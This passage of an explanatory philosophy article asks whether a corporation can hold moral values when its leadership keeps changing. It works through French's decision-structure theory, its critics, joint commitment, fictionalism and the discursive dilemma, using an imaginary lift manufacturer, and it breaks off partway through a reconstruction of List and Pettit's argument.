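# Can a corporation hold moral values when its board and executives keep changing?

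## What does it mean to say that a corporation holds a value?

A corporation is an organisation, usually a business company, that can own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. People often say that one company values honesty or that another cares nothing for safety, and many companies publish lists of the values they claim to hold. Philosophers, lawyers and management scholars disagree about whether such descriptions can be true of the company itself, or only of the people who work in it. Much of the difficulty comes from turnover. Directors and executives exercise judgement on a company's behalf, but they hold their posts for a limited time. If that judgement really belongs to them, the company may lose it when they leave.

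### Who decides in a company

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors. The board makes the main decisions and appoints the senior executives, who run the business from day to day under a chief executive. Employees do most of the work and usually have no vote on any of this. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do. Every director must be a human being, and a majority vote of the directors present at a valid meeting counts as the act of the board. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause. Shareholders must also consent to some major transactions, but the board makes the ordinary business decisions, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains.

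In *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, the philosopher Philip Pettit contrasts a company with a club, whose actions are those of its members. A company has directors who govern it, shareholders who invest in it, and managers and workers whom it employs, and Pettit finds no class of members that we could equate with the company. He concludes that we have little option but to speak of the company as something apart from these groups. This conclusion is about how we must talk, and it leaves open whether a company has a mind of any sort.

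The people at the top change steadily but not all at once. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2026) counted 364 new independent directors at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, or 0.7 per board. They made up 7% of all independent directors, according to Morrison's *S&P 500 Board Composition* (2026). At that pace, a board would take about fourteen years to replace all its independent directors. Chief executives change more often. PwC's *Today's CEOs* (2026) reports that between 10% and 13% of S&P 500 companies appointed a new one in each year from 2016 to 2025. In the broader S&P 1500, their average tenure fell from 9.2 years in 2024 to 8.5 in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. Still, 60% of the chief executives those companies hired in 2025 came from inside, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), so a new leader has often already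 spent years in the firm.

An imaginary company makes passenger lifts, and its three directors decide by majority vote. Years ago an earlier board adopted a rule that the company does not sell a lift with a serious fault that is likely to occur. A fault is serious if it could injure someone, and likely if the engineers expect it to appear in ordinary use. The rule therefore does not block the sale of a lift because its button lamp often fails, or because it has a dangerous fault that the engineers think will almost never occur. All three founding directors have since left, and the rule is still in force. Does the company value the safety of its passengers?

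### Why legal personhood does not settle it

The lift maker is a legal person, so it can have rights or duties, but this does not show that it holds values, such as judging the safety of passengers to be important. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) describes two main kinds of legal person: natural persons, who are born human beings, and artificial persons, such as limited companies and states. On one version of what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, anything that holds a legal right or bears a legal duty is a legal person, and many writers think that a legal system could confer the status on virtually anything. Even a newborn baby is a legal person, although nobody holds a baby responsible for its actions.

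Donaldson (2019), a business ethicist, warns against the logical error of denying the antecedent in this debate. If every human person has a right to religious freedom, it does not follow that anything other than a human person lacks that right. Similarly, even if the slogan that corporations are not people is correct, it does not show that corporations have no values, since human beings might not be the only things that can have them.

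An article in INSEAD Knowledge calls the debate about corporate personhood a red herring, because a court might be justified in convicting a company just to deter others, even if the company is not a person in any interesting sense. If that is right, criminal convictions are weak evidence that companies can hold values, and the moral question needs a separate test.

### What valuing involves

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, supplies an account of valuing that is exact enough to use as a checklist. He separates valuing a thing from believing that it is valuable. A person may sincerely believe that opera is valuable and never give it a thought. Valuing, for Scheffler, is a cluster of attitudes and dispositions that normally includes four elements:

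- **Belief.** The person believes that the thing is valuable. A lift engineer who values passengers' safety thinks that it matters.
- **Emotion.** The person is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, which vary with the circumstances. The engineer feels dread on discovering a cracked bracket and relief on hearing that nobody was in the lift.
- **Merit.** The person tends to experience those emotions as deserved. The engineer who overlooked the crack feels guilty and takes the guilt to be the right response, where someone else might dismiss it as nerves.
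- **Reasons.** The person is disposed to treat certain facts about the thing as reasons for action when a decision bears on it. For the engineer, the crack counts in favour of delaying the sale, whether or not anyone offers a bonus for finding it.

Scheffler explained in an interview with Richard Marshall that these reasons are *pro tanto*, meaning that they count for something but other reasons may outweigh them. This is a fair standard for companies too. If a lift maker once accepts a small risk because a hospital urgently needs a lift, that doesn't show it is indifferent to safety. But if risk to passengers never changed any of its decisions, it would be hard to see in what sense it valued safety.

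Scheffler was writing about human beings, and he said that valuing *normally* involves these four elements, but he did not claim that anything that values must have them all. Two of the four concern emotion, which is where a company looks least like a person. A philosopher who treats all four as essential will set a high standard for companies. One who thinks only the belief and the responsiveness to reasons are essential will set a lower standard, by which holding a moral value means judging something morally important and treating it as a reason for action over time. Much of the disagreement about corporate values is about which standard to use.

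A value is easy to confuse with a preference, which ranks one option above another. The lift maker may prefer one steel supplier to another without anyone thinking that the choice matters in itself or that a change would call for regret. Scheffler told Marshall that his account rules out treating valuing as simply a kind of desiring, and preferences like this one show why.

A goal is a state of affairs that someone sets out to bring about, such as selling five hundred lifts this year. A company can reach that goal in November and be done with it, but it never finishes valuing safety. *Scheffler, Tradition and Value* (Kumar, 2018) sets out Scheffler's distinction between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it solely as a means to a separate end. If a lift maker avoids faults only because accidents lead to lawsuits, it values safety as a means to profit, and would probably stop caring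 about it wherever lawsuits are cheap. A *moral* value, such as honesty or the safety of others, gives its holder reasons that don't depend on the holder's own advantage. Safe lifts are usually good business, so a company that holds safety as a moral value and one that values it only for profit may look the same from outside for years, and differ only when safety costs more than it saves.

Finally, a published values statement is evidence of what managers wanted customers to think. The lift maker could promise on its website to put safety first and act quite differently in practice. The rule about serious and likely faults is more than a slogan, since it sets out what engineers and directors should do with a particular lift. But a board could keep such a rule purely from fear of the regulator, so having the rule is only evidence that the company values safety.

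### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and so can have duties and deserve blame. A moral patient is something whose own interests count morally, so others can wrong it. An ordinary adult is both. A baby is only a moral patient, because people can wrong it but it has no duties.

The philosopher Jon Garthoff thinks a company is a moral agent but not a moral patient, meaning that it can have obligations but nobody owes it anything for its own sake. Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues summarise his argument in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*. He holds that obligations depend on the capacity to think about reasons and regulate action accordingly, and a company has procedures through which a group can do this. Moral standing, in his view, depends on conscious awareness, on being able to feel pleasure and pain, and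 a company feels nothing. Both claims are open to dispute, and Mansell and colleagues note that business ethicists disagree even on whether companies are moral agents.

Whether the lift maker values safety is a question about agency, meaning whether it can make judgements and act on them. Someone can answer yes without believing that the lift maker can suffer or that it would be cruel to dissolve it. But Scheffler's list makes this distinction less clear than Garthoff's argument suggests. If valuing requires the capacity for emotion, and emotion requires conscious feeling, then a company that feels nothing could have duties concerning safety and still not value it.

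### The continuity objection

The case against corporate values that starts from changes of leadership can be set out in steps:

1. A company's moral judgement is only the judgement of the directors and executives who currently decide for it.
2. Shareholders and boards keep replacing those people, and the newcomers may judge differently.
3. So the judgement that guides the company can change whenever its leaders change.
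4. To hold a moral value, a thing must have a judgement of its own, must keep that judgement reasonably stable, and must remain the same thing while it does so.
5. Therefore a company does not hold moral values.

The turnover figures support the first half of step 2, at least over a decade or two. Whether newcomers judge differently is a separate question of fact. The main philosophical claims are in steps 1 and 4, and step 4 combines three separate demands. People who raise the continuity objection may mean any one of them, and an adequate reply to one may not answer the others.

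On what may be called the *ownership* reading, the company has no judgement of its own. Three directors have opinions about lifts, and "the company's view" is shorthand for whatever most of them think. This is an old position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that "value belongs to the individual", and R. S. Downie, who argued in 1969 that collectives have no moral faults because they make no moral choices. Turnover makes the position easier to see, but it would be just as strong if the same three directors sat on the lift maker's board for ever and never changed their minds. To answer it, a defender of corporate values must show that a judgement can belong to the company and not simply to the people who voted. Peter French tries to do this by appealing to a company's internal decision structure,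 meaning its roles, procedures and policies.

On the *stability* reading, even if the company makes judgements, they change too easily to amount to a value. Suppose that a new board at the lift maker scraps the rule on faults, the next board restores it, and a third waters it down. Few people would say that a person who wavered like this valued safety. Scheffler offers a reason, since he sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to be preserved. But people also revise their values, sometimes for excellent reasons, so the objector cannot demand that a judgement never change. The objection therefore depends on how much change is too much, and on evidence about how much occurs when a board turns over. If every new director happened to share the old directors' view of safety, there would be no instability to object to.

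The *identity* reading would still raise a problem even with that perfect agreement. If the lift maker keeps exactly the same rule but replaces every director and employee, sells its factory, merges with a maker of escalators and takes a new name, the company that applies the rule now may be a different company from the one that adopted it. In that case, two companies have held similar values one after the other, rather than one company holding a value throughout. Delaware law partly answers this problem, since a company is not dissolved by failing to elect officers. The philosopher David Cooper, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites, argued that a collective can exist with varying membership. But neither point settles how much else can change before the company becomes a different one.

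People sometimes treat a company as the same moral agent even after its entire leadership has changed. In 1944 and 1945, Mitsubishi forced James T. Murphy, an American prisoner of war, to work in a copper mine with little heat and amid fatal outbreaks of pneumonia. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, describes how seven Mitsubishi executives met Murphy privately in Los Angeles in 2015, apologised for specific abuses and bowed to him. After seventy years, it is very unlikely that any of the seven had helped run the mine, so their apology makes literal sense only if the company that wronged Murphy still existed and could answer for what it had done. Yet the senior executive, Hikari Kimura, expressed remorse in terms that cannot apply to a company, speaking of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being".

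## Can a decision belong to the company rather than to the people who made it?

When Mitsubishi's executives apologised to James Murphy, they treated decisions that other men had made long before as the company's own. The American philosopher Peter French gave the best-known argument that a decision can belong to a company, first in a 1979 article, *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, and then in a 1984 book, *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*. If French is right, the continuity objection fails at its first step, because a company's judgement is more than that of whoever is now in charge.

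### How a vote becomes an act of the company

French began his argument with responsibility. *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of lecture notes on his 1979 article, distinguishes two meanings of the word. Sometimes people only want to know who or what caused an event. At other times they mean that someone has to answer for it, usually to a person with whom they already have a relationship, such as a contract or a promise. French thought a company could have to answer for an event only if it had acted intentionally. Talk of the company's intentions also could not be "only a shorthand way of attributing intentions" to its directors, a phrase that *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* quotes from the article.

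French used an undemanding notion of intention. According to Ouyang and Shiner (1995), in *Organizations and Agency*, it comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under some true description. If Jo empties a cup into the sink without realising it holds your coffee, Jo did not mean to throw away your coffee but did mean to empty the cup, so the act is Jo's. If someone knocks Don's arm and the coffee spills, no true description of the spill makes it something Don intended, so Don is not its agent.

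French thought that a company's internal decision structure makes descriptions of this kind true of the company. The structure consists of a chart of roles, which shows who holds each position and who has power over whom, and a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the company's. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as majority voting on the board. Others concern policy and require that a decision also fit the company's established aims and principles. French compared the structure to chess, where the kinds of piece are like the roles, the permitted moves are like the rules, and a game is more than the movement of any one piece.

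French distinguished a company's general policy from its public image. He called the policy the "basic belief of the corporation", a phrase he borrowed from a businessman. This policy, rather than the statement on the company's website, is the closest thing in his theory to a corporate value.

At the imaginary lift maker, engineers report a cracked bracket that is likely to fail and could injure someone. The three directors meet and raise their hands to delay the sale. The chart shows that these three hold the seats on the board, and the procedural rules make their vote a board decision. The delay also carries out the old policy on serious and likely faults. So the event can truthfully be described in two ways, as three people raising their hands and as the lift maker delaying a sale to protect its passengers. Raymond Pfeiffer reports in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate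 Moral Personhood* (1990) that French called the structure a "redescription license".

The company's reason for a decision may differ from the directors' private reasons. One director might want to embarrass the sales manager, another might fear a lawsuit, and a third might owe the chief engineer a favour. French would still say that the company acted for safety, because the decision carried out its policy.

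This seems too generous. If the directors would have voted the same way without any policy, the policy did not cause their vote, even though the vote was consistent with it. In Davidson's theory, the reasons for which someone acts also cause the action, and French wrote of corporate desires and beliefs as causes. So to show that the lift maker acted from a concern for safety, French needs evidence that the policy affected how the directors voted.

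### Charts, customs and broken rules

An organisation chart can be a poor guide to who decides. The lift maker's chief engineer may settle every question about faults over lunch with the chair, leaving the board to approve whatever they agreed. John Danley's 1980 paper *Corporate Moral Agency: The Case for Anthropological Bigotry* turns this difficulty into a dilemma. The official structure misdescribes how companies work, but if we redraw it to match what people really do, we lose the standard for telling the company's acts from the unauthorised acts of its staff.

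French has a reasonable reply, because the structure he describes includes customs as well as formal rules. If everyone at the lift maker treats the lunchtime agreement as final, the lunch is part of how the company decides. The custom can still serve as a standard, since a salesman who ships the lift anyway has broken it. The rules of English grammar also depend on how people speak, yet individual speakers make mistakes. But the reply means that nobody can find out what a company has decided just by reading its chart, because they also have to learn which customs its people accept as settling the matter.

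Danley also argued that a company could never act illegally if its structure, including its charter, defined which acts were its own. A charter does not authorise crimes, so any crime would have to be the work of individuals.

A similar problem arises for values. If the board votes to sell the lift with the cracked bracket, it follows the right procedure but violates the policy on faults. If French says that the sale was therefore not the company's act, then the lift maker can never betray its own values, and living up to them is no achievement. It would be better to use procedure to decide whether an act is the company's, and then use the policy to judge whether the act was in keeping with the company's values. This changes French's theory, which ties corporate intention to established policy, but it allows for a company that acts against its own values.

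Danley's other complaint was that French uses "intend" in a sense so weak that it also applies to machines. People say that a chess computer intends to answer one pawn move with another, without concluding that the computer is a moral person. Danley preferred to see a company as a machine that a few people design and operate for their own benefit, and thought that moral concern should focus on the operators.

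Patricia Werhane, another critic of French, imagined Robotron, a company run entirely by robots and computers. She argued that it would have a decision structure and intentions in French's sense but would not be a moral agent. Thomas Donaldson objected that a company's rules without its people are only marks on paper and cannot intend anything. Ouyang and Shiner reply on French's behalf that such critics assume a full human notion of intention, when his argument needs only Davidson's.

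The reply saves the claim that companies have intentions, but such an undemanding notion of intention gives little support to French's conclusion that companies are "full-fledged moral persons". *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* adds an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If you light a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn, the tree will blossom, as if it thought that spring had come. If intentions of this sort are so common, having them cannot be enough for moral agency. French's argument may show that the lift maker delayed the sale intentionally, but it does not show that the company can judge passengers' safety to be morally important.

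### Crowds and companies

French also thought that companies differ in kind from crowds. In the 1984 book, he called a collection of people an *aggregate* if any change in its membership makes it a different collection, and gave mobs, teenage gangs and a person's neighbours as examples. A *conglomerate* is an organisation whose identity is more than the combined identities of the people in it, such as a club, a university, an army or a company. When a mob lynches someone, blaming the mob is a short way of blaming each person who took part, but French thought that people could blame a company without blaming anyone in it.

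A conglomerate is more than a list of its members, so it keeps its identity when they leave and other people take over their positions. French's example was Gulf Oil, whose workforce was so large and changed so constantly that it was hard to list. He argued that the company's own employees would deny that their absence altered it in any "essential" way. He also claimed that all conglomerates have three features that aggregates lack: decision procedures, standards of conduct stricter than those outside, and roles that give some members power over others.

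Pfeiffer attacked this distinction from both sides. French's aggregates included the neighbours who, in the version of the story that both philosophers use, watched passively while a man murdered Kitty Genovese. Pfeiffer pointed out that even they might have had a rudimentary way of deciding. A woman on the second floor might have done nothing because a man on the third seemed unconcerned. Everyone might have run to help if a strong neighbour had shouted. An apartment manager who controlled the leases would have had power over the others. These details are invented, but they make it plausible that crowds and companies differ only in degree.

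The other half of the criticism concerns companies. Pfeiffer imagines people who retired from Gulf Oil ten years ago. A court has since convicted Gulf of a repugnant practice that began after they left, and nothing else important has changed except the staff. The retirees now say, "It just isn't the same company." French could answer that the policies and culture are still the same, but that answer doesn't rely on membership, which he had offered as the single test for telling an aggregate from a conglomerate. Pfeiffer adds that the retirees' verdict depends on their purposes. If Gulf had done something admirable instead, the same people might have insisted that it was still their old company.

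The retirees may only mean that Gulf has changed a great deal. A man's friends may say he is not the same person since the war, but they still think he owes his mortgage. If the retirees mean something like this, their remark is compatible with Gulf having remained the same company. Pfeiffer would reply that calling it the same company is partly a convention we keep for purposes such as tax, debt and legal redress. That seems true, but many things that nobody regards as unreal, such as a country's borders, are also partly conventions.

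Pfeiffer's most useful case for the question of values is a company in anarchy, whose confused staff ignore every policy. It is still a company, and by the membership test it may still be a conglomerate, but it has no working decision structure. So being a conglomerate does not guarantee that a company can decide anything. Pfeiffer allows that the three features might still serve as criteria of moral personhood, in which case moral personhood would be a matter of degree. French could accept this and give up the sharp line between crowds and companies. The lift maker could then hold a value to the extent that its procedures work, and could lose it through disorder even if nobody repealed the rule.

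### Intentions that are only "as if"

None of these repairs would satisfy Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist who thinks French looks for intentions in the wrong place. In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), he argued that a company carries out and shapes its members' intentions, but that actions always originate in the members. Willem Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls this the strongest sustained objection to views like French's. An engineer who signs a safety certificate forms an intention in her own mind and moves her own hand. The lift maker has no mind or hand, so it can sign a certificate only when somebody signs on its behalf.

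Velasquez sharpened the argument twenty years later in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003). According to Fourie, he distinguished *intrinsic* intentionality from *as-if* intentionality. Human beings have the intrinsic kind because their beliefs and purposes exist in a conscious mind. A company has only the as-if kind, either because we describe it by analogy with a person or because an authority, often a legal system, declares that everyone must treat it as though it had intentions. On this view, French's recognition rules are such declarations. People have agreed to treat three raised hands as the lift maker's decision, but their agreement cannot give the lift maker a mind.

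Velasquez also traced a central argument for corporate agency to a mistake deriving from the *fallacy of division*, the error of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A company can merge with another company and no employee can, but this doesn't show that the company is a separate agent. Forty people can surround a house, which none of them can do alone, and nobody thinks this requires an additional agent.

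David Rönnegard gave a simpler argument for the same conclusion in his 2013 article *How Autonomy Alone Debunks Corporate Moral Agency*. He argued that a moral agent must be able to form its own intentions and act on them, and that a company cannot do either independently of human beings. The lift maker, for example, cannot make a decision if all three directors stay at home.

The usual reply is that people depend on their parts too. Nobody can form an intention without neurons, yet we do not conclude that neurons are the real agents. Philip Pettit and Christian List, who defend the reality of group agents, use this comparison repeatedly. Unlike neurons, however, directors have aims of their own, and a director who dislikes the rule on faults can try to get round it. So the comparison helps only where a company's procedures keep its decisions in line with its policies even when some of its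 members would prefer otherwise.

Velasquez's concession that companies shape their members' intentions may be more damaging to the continuity objection. A new director who has never thought about brackets learns to ask whether a fault is serious and whether it is likely, because the rule requires it. Her intention to delay the sale is her own, but she would not have formed it without a rule that other people adopted before she arrived. Velasquez may be right to trace the rule back to the founders' minds, but then the judgement that guides the company is partly that of people who left long ago. An individualist can deny that the lift maker has a mind and still reject the claim that its judgement is only that of its present leaders.

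### Values that people hold together

Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher who works on how people act in groups, bases her account on *joint commitment*. When Jack decides to go swimming tomorrow, he commits himself, and he can cancel the commitment by changing his mind. If two people jointly commit to walking up a hill, neither can cancel the commitment alone. According to Seumas Miller's review of Gilbert's *Joint Commitment*, people make such a commitment when each expresses readiness to pursue the goal with the other "as a body" and both know that they have done so. They must then act, as far as they can, as a single body with that goal would act, and each has a right to the other's cooperation.

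On this account, people share a value when they are jointly committed to upholding it as a body, whatever they privately think. Gilbert gives a similar example about intention, in which Ned and Olive agree to walk to the top of a hill. Each privately realises that they will only get halfway, but neither mentions it. Gilbert says they still share the intention to reach the top. By the same reasoning, the lift maker's directors could share a commitment to safety even if each had privately stopped caring about it. Any of them could still rebuke a colleague who proposed selling the faulty lift.

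Miller, whose theory explains joint action through individuals' intentions and shared goals, doubts that Ned and Olive still share an intention. He thinks they may still have obligations, but that these come from their agreement. He also asks why two expressions of readiness to commit should amount to a commitment, since telling someone I am ready to do something does not usually commit me to doing it.

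He also offers a counterexample. John and Mary are strangers in adjacent locked rooms, and a machine in the wall between them will give each a bar of chocolate if both insert their keys. Each knows the other is in this situation, but they cannot communicate. They act together, yet neither seems to have any right to the other's help. This is a good objection to the claim that all joint action involves joint commitment, but a weaker one to the claim that colleagues can share a value in Gilbert's way, because board members talk to each other, record what they agree and complain when someone ignores it.

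On Gilbert's conditions, employees who never took part in a value are not parties to it. A cleaner who joined the lift maker last week and has never heard of the rule on faults has not expressed readiness to uphold it. The cleaner's employment contract may create a duty to follow instructions, but having that duty is different from sharing a value. But Gilbert also applies her account to whole political societies, where few people explicitly declare a commitment, so ordinary participation must sometimes be enough. An engineer who has checked brackets for years and criticises colleagues who skip the check has probably joined in, while someone who keeps quiet because they need the job may not have.

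So a value that people hold by joint commitment may belong to a group much smaller than the company, such as the board and the engineers but not the sales department. To call it the company's value, we need some reason to let that group speak for the whole, and French's rules about roles and procedures are the obvious place to look for one. In *Moral Responsibility, Shared Values, and Corporate Culture*, Dempsey (2015) also starts with the members and defines corporate culture as the intrinsic values that they share and that underpin the organisation's goals. If the salespeople care only about commission, that definition also leaves open whose values count.

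### The case for a useful fiction

A fictionalist finds it convenient to say that the lift maker values safety but denies that this is literally true. Pettit, in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), distinguished three versions of this view and rejected them all. On the expressive version, talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphor for the beliefs of its members. On the pragmatic version, which Pettit finds in Thomas Hobbes, the group's agency belongs to the person or committee that speaks for it. On the theoretical version, a group agent is a device for explaining and predicting behaviour, as when scholars of international relations write that one country wants to cut its defence budget but fears its neighbour will not.

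The most developed recent defence is Lars Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023). Moen relies on a principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more mind to a thing than we need to understand its behaviour. He accepts that a group cannot always adopt its members' majority views, because these can be jointly inconsistent even when every member is consistent (the discursive dilemma). But he argues that individuals, not the group, still control the group's judgement, because someone chooses which questions to put to the vote and voters can misreport their beliefs to get the result they want. He cites a theorem that, with three or more possible outcomes, every procedure except dictatorship can be manipulated in this way.

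One of Moen's examples also applies to the lift maker. All three directors believe that a cracked bracket could injure someone, but two of them think it is unlikely to fail and want the sale to go ahead. The board votes separately on whether the fault is serious and whether it is likely, and it blocks the sale only if the answer to both is yes. The two directors don't know how the others will vote on likelihood, so to be safe they also vote that the fault is not serious. The minutes now record that the bracket could not hurt anyone, which no director believes. If we treat the company as an agent, it has formed a baffling false belief despite plain evidence, but the directors' aims explain the result. Moen argued in an earlier paper that treating groups as agents fails to explain or predict their behaviour in such cases.

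This is a serious challenge to anyone who takes a company's official findings to be its beliefs. But the theorem shows only that manipulation is possible, and how often directors misreport their views is an empirical question. Moen also infers what directors wanted from how they voted. If a director votes sincerely on the separate questions and dislikes the result, he infers that she cared more about those questions than about the result. If she misreports her views, he infers the opposite. Unless someone finds out what she wanted before she voted, he can explain almost any outcome by attributing a suitable preference to her.

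Individualists may also find support in research on cooperation. Irina Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account of group agency with one based on the work of Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies how humans evolved to align their intentions. If alignment between individuals explains what a company does, we have no explanatory reason to add an intention that belongs to the company itself.

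### What could tell a real intention from a fiction?

Moen's argument depends on what best explains behaviour, so evidence could count for or against it. A researcher might interview the lift maker's directors in confidence before each of fifty decisions and record what each believes about the fault and what result each wants. If these private views predicted every vote, and knowing the company's policy added nothing, then "the company values safety" would be a summary of what the directors want. If the board kept blocking sales that most directors privately wanted to approve, the policy would explain some of the board's behaviour.

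Moen could reply that the directors wanted to obey the rule, or feared what would happen if they broke it. That may well be true, so the researcher would have to ask about those motives and see what happens when the rule changes but the directors stay the same. If the same three people start approving risky lifts as soon as they repeal the rule, it was probably affecting their decisions. This would supply the causal link that French's argument lacks, although an individualist could still treat the rule as part of the directors' surroundings, much like the law. It would also help to know whether anyone at the company notices and reverses a sale that breaks the policy when the people involved would rather let it stand.

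Velasquez could accept all these results and still deny that the lift maker intends anything, because he thinks it lacks a conscious mind. Records of its votes could not show that it has one.

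## Can a company reach a judgement that its directors do not share?

On the ownership reading of the continuity objection, "the company's view" is shorthand for whatever most of its directors think, so a board that follows its own procedures correctly can never reach a view that most of its members reject. But a court can reach such a view. Kornhauser and Sager, in *The Many as One*, describe three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge believes both things. The second believes the defendant did what the contract ruled out, but that the contract was invalid. The third believes the contract was valid, but that the defendant kept to it.

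Two of the three judges think there was a valid contract, and two think there was a breach, but two think the defendant is not liable. The defendant loses if the court votes issue by issue and wins if it votes on the case as a whole. The American law professors Kornhauser and Sager named this the *doctrinal paradox*.

### Three directors and one lift

The lift maker's rule has the same form, since it blocks a sale only when a fault is both serious and likely. Suppose the doors of a new lift sometimes close too early. The engineers' report is ambiguous, and the three directors disagree about it. Director A thinks the doors could injure someone but will almost never close early. Director B expects them to close early every week but press too gently to hurt anyone. Director C thinks they will often close early and could injure someone.

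| | Is the fault serious? | Is it likely? | Should the company withhold the lift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director applies the rule correctly, but the three majority views in the bottom row contradict it.

Under a *conclusion-based* procedure, the board votes only on whether to withhold the lift, and it decides to sell by two votes to one. Under a *premise-based* procedure, it votes on the two questions about the fault and applies the rule to the results. The company then withholds the lift, even though A and B both think it is fit to sell and nobody has lied, miscounted or misunderstood the rule.

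Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives a more extreme example, in which a group endorses something that every member rejects. Three workers who own a company together must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and each of them could bear the loss. One worker doubts that the danger is serious, another that the protection would work, and the third that the loss is bearable, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition still passes by two votes to one, so a premise-based procedure commits the group to making the sacrifice.

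Pettit calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise for any group that wants reasons for what it does. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule the majority. It can keep them consistent without putting the premises first. The lift maker's board could keep its vote to sell and overturn one of its findings, for example by recording that the fault was not likely after all.

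Both procedures have a drawback. If the board votes only on the sale, the company has no official view of the fault. When an injured passenger asks why it sold the lift, the chair can only say that two directors wanted to, for reasons that contradict each other. If the board votes on the premises, the company can give a reason for its decision, but it overrides the considered opinion of two of the three directors whom the shareholders elected to decide.

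Kornhauser and Sager don't think a group should always decide by voting on reasons. They imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about the food, while Jane wants to go somewhere close. Patricia prefers the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Jane prefers it because it is around the corner, though she agrees with Lisa that the rib restaurant has better food. If the friends voted on reasons, they would decide that food is what matters and that the rib restaurant's is better, so they would end up at a restaurant that only Lisa wants. Kornhauser and Sager think this would be bizarre. People have the final say over their own preferences, whereas a judgement has to meet a standard outside the person who makes it.

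The lift maker's directors can choose a cabin's colour by preference, as the friends choose a restaurant, but whether a set of doors could injure someone doesn't depend on the directors' preferences. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, report that Kornhauser and Sager give more weight to votes on reasons when a group is trying to find the truth. They also report Kornhauser and Sager's suggestion that a court could hold a separate vote on which method to use. This would be a poor idea for the lift maker if the directors already knew each other's opinions, because A and B would choose the method that let them sell. A premise-based procedure can separate the company's judgement from the directors' only if somebody has fixed the procedure in advance.

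A, B and C all accept the rule on faults and disagree only about the doors, which is a matter of fact. Disagreement over moral principles can also produce a dilemma. Suppose that the lift maker's old models are wearing out, and the board agrees that the company ought to repair them free of charge if and only if two principles hold: the company is answerable for what earlier boards sold, and being answerable includes paying for repairs. A accepts only the first principle, B accepts only the second, and C accepts both. A premise-based procedure then yields the moral judgement that the company ought to pay, which A and B both reject.

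### Why a better voting procedure does not help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure can avoid the problem if it must also meet some conditions that look reasonable. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, set out four conditions in the form that List and Pettit gave them in a later book, *Group Agency* (2011):

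- **Universal domain.** The procedure gives a result for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's views are also consistent and complete. Completeness means that, for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either the proposition or its denial.
- **Anonymity.** Every member's views have equal weight, so if two directors swapped opinions, the result would stay the same.
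- **Systematicity.** The group's view on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and it depends on their views in the same way for every proposition.

The vote on the lift doors shows why a board of three cannot meet all four. Let P be "the fault is serious" and Q be "the fault is likely". Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the board's judgement on a proposition depends only on how many directors accept it, so the board must treat any two propositions with equal support alike. Two directors accept P, two accept Q, and two (A and B) accept "P and Q are not both true", so the board must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q are both true", which also contradict each other.

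The argument extends to larger boards. For a board of five, we add one director who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither. This adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so they still have equal support. Repeating this step covers every larger odd number. On a board with an even number of members, if half the directors accept P and half reject it, then P and its denial have equal support, and the board must accept both or neither.

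The proof does not assume majority voting, so the result also covers a board that requires two-thirds support or unanimity. Every procedure fails at least one of the conditions. Majority voting on every question can produce inconsistent judgements. Letting the chief executive decide alone violates anonymity. A unanimity rule keeps the board consistent but leaves it with no view whenever the directors disagree, and Pettit objects that such a group could not settle many pressing questions. The premise-based procedure violates systematicity, because the votes on P and Q decide whether to withhold the lift, regardless of what the directors think about withholding it.

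### From the theorem to a mind

Pettit uses the dilemma against Hobbes's view that a group only borrows its mind from the person or committee that speaks for it. He agrees that this is true when one person speaks for the group. But he argues that a company cannot simply borrow the views of a majority, because those views may be inconsistent, and people could not do business with a company that contradicted itself and ignored their complaints. So its members have to watch for contradictions and correct them. In what he calls the *straw-vote* procedure, they check after every vote whether the result fits what they have already endorsed, and look for a compromise if it doesn't. Pettit says they make up the corporate mind when they choose which view to give up.

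His 2003 paper draws a bolder conclusion, that some groups are minded in a way "starkly discontinuous with the mentality of their members". Alexander and Morley reconstruct the path from the theorem to irreducible group agents, roughly as follows:

1. No group can meet all four conditions.
2. Most groups meet universal domain and collective rationality.
3. So most groups violate anonymity or systematicity.
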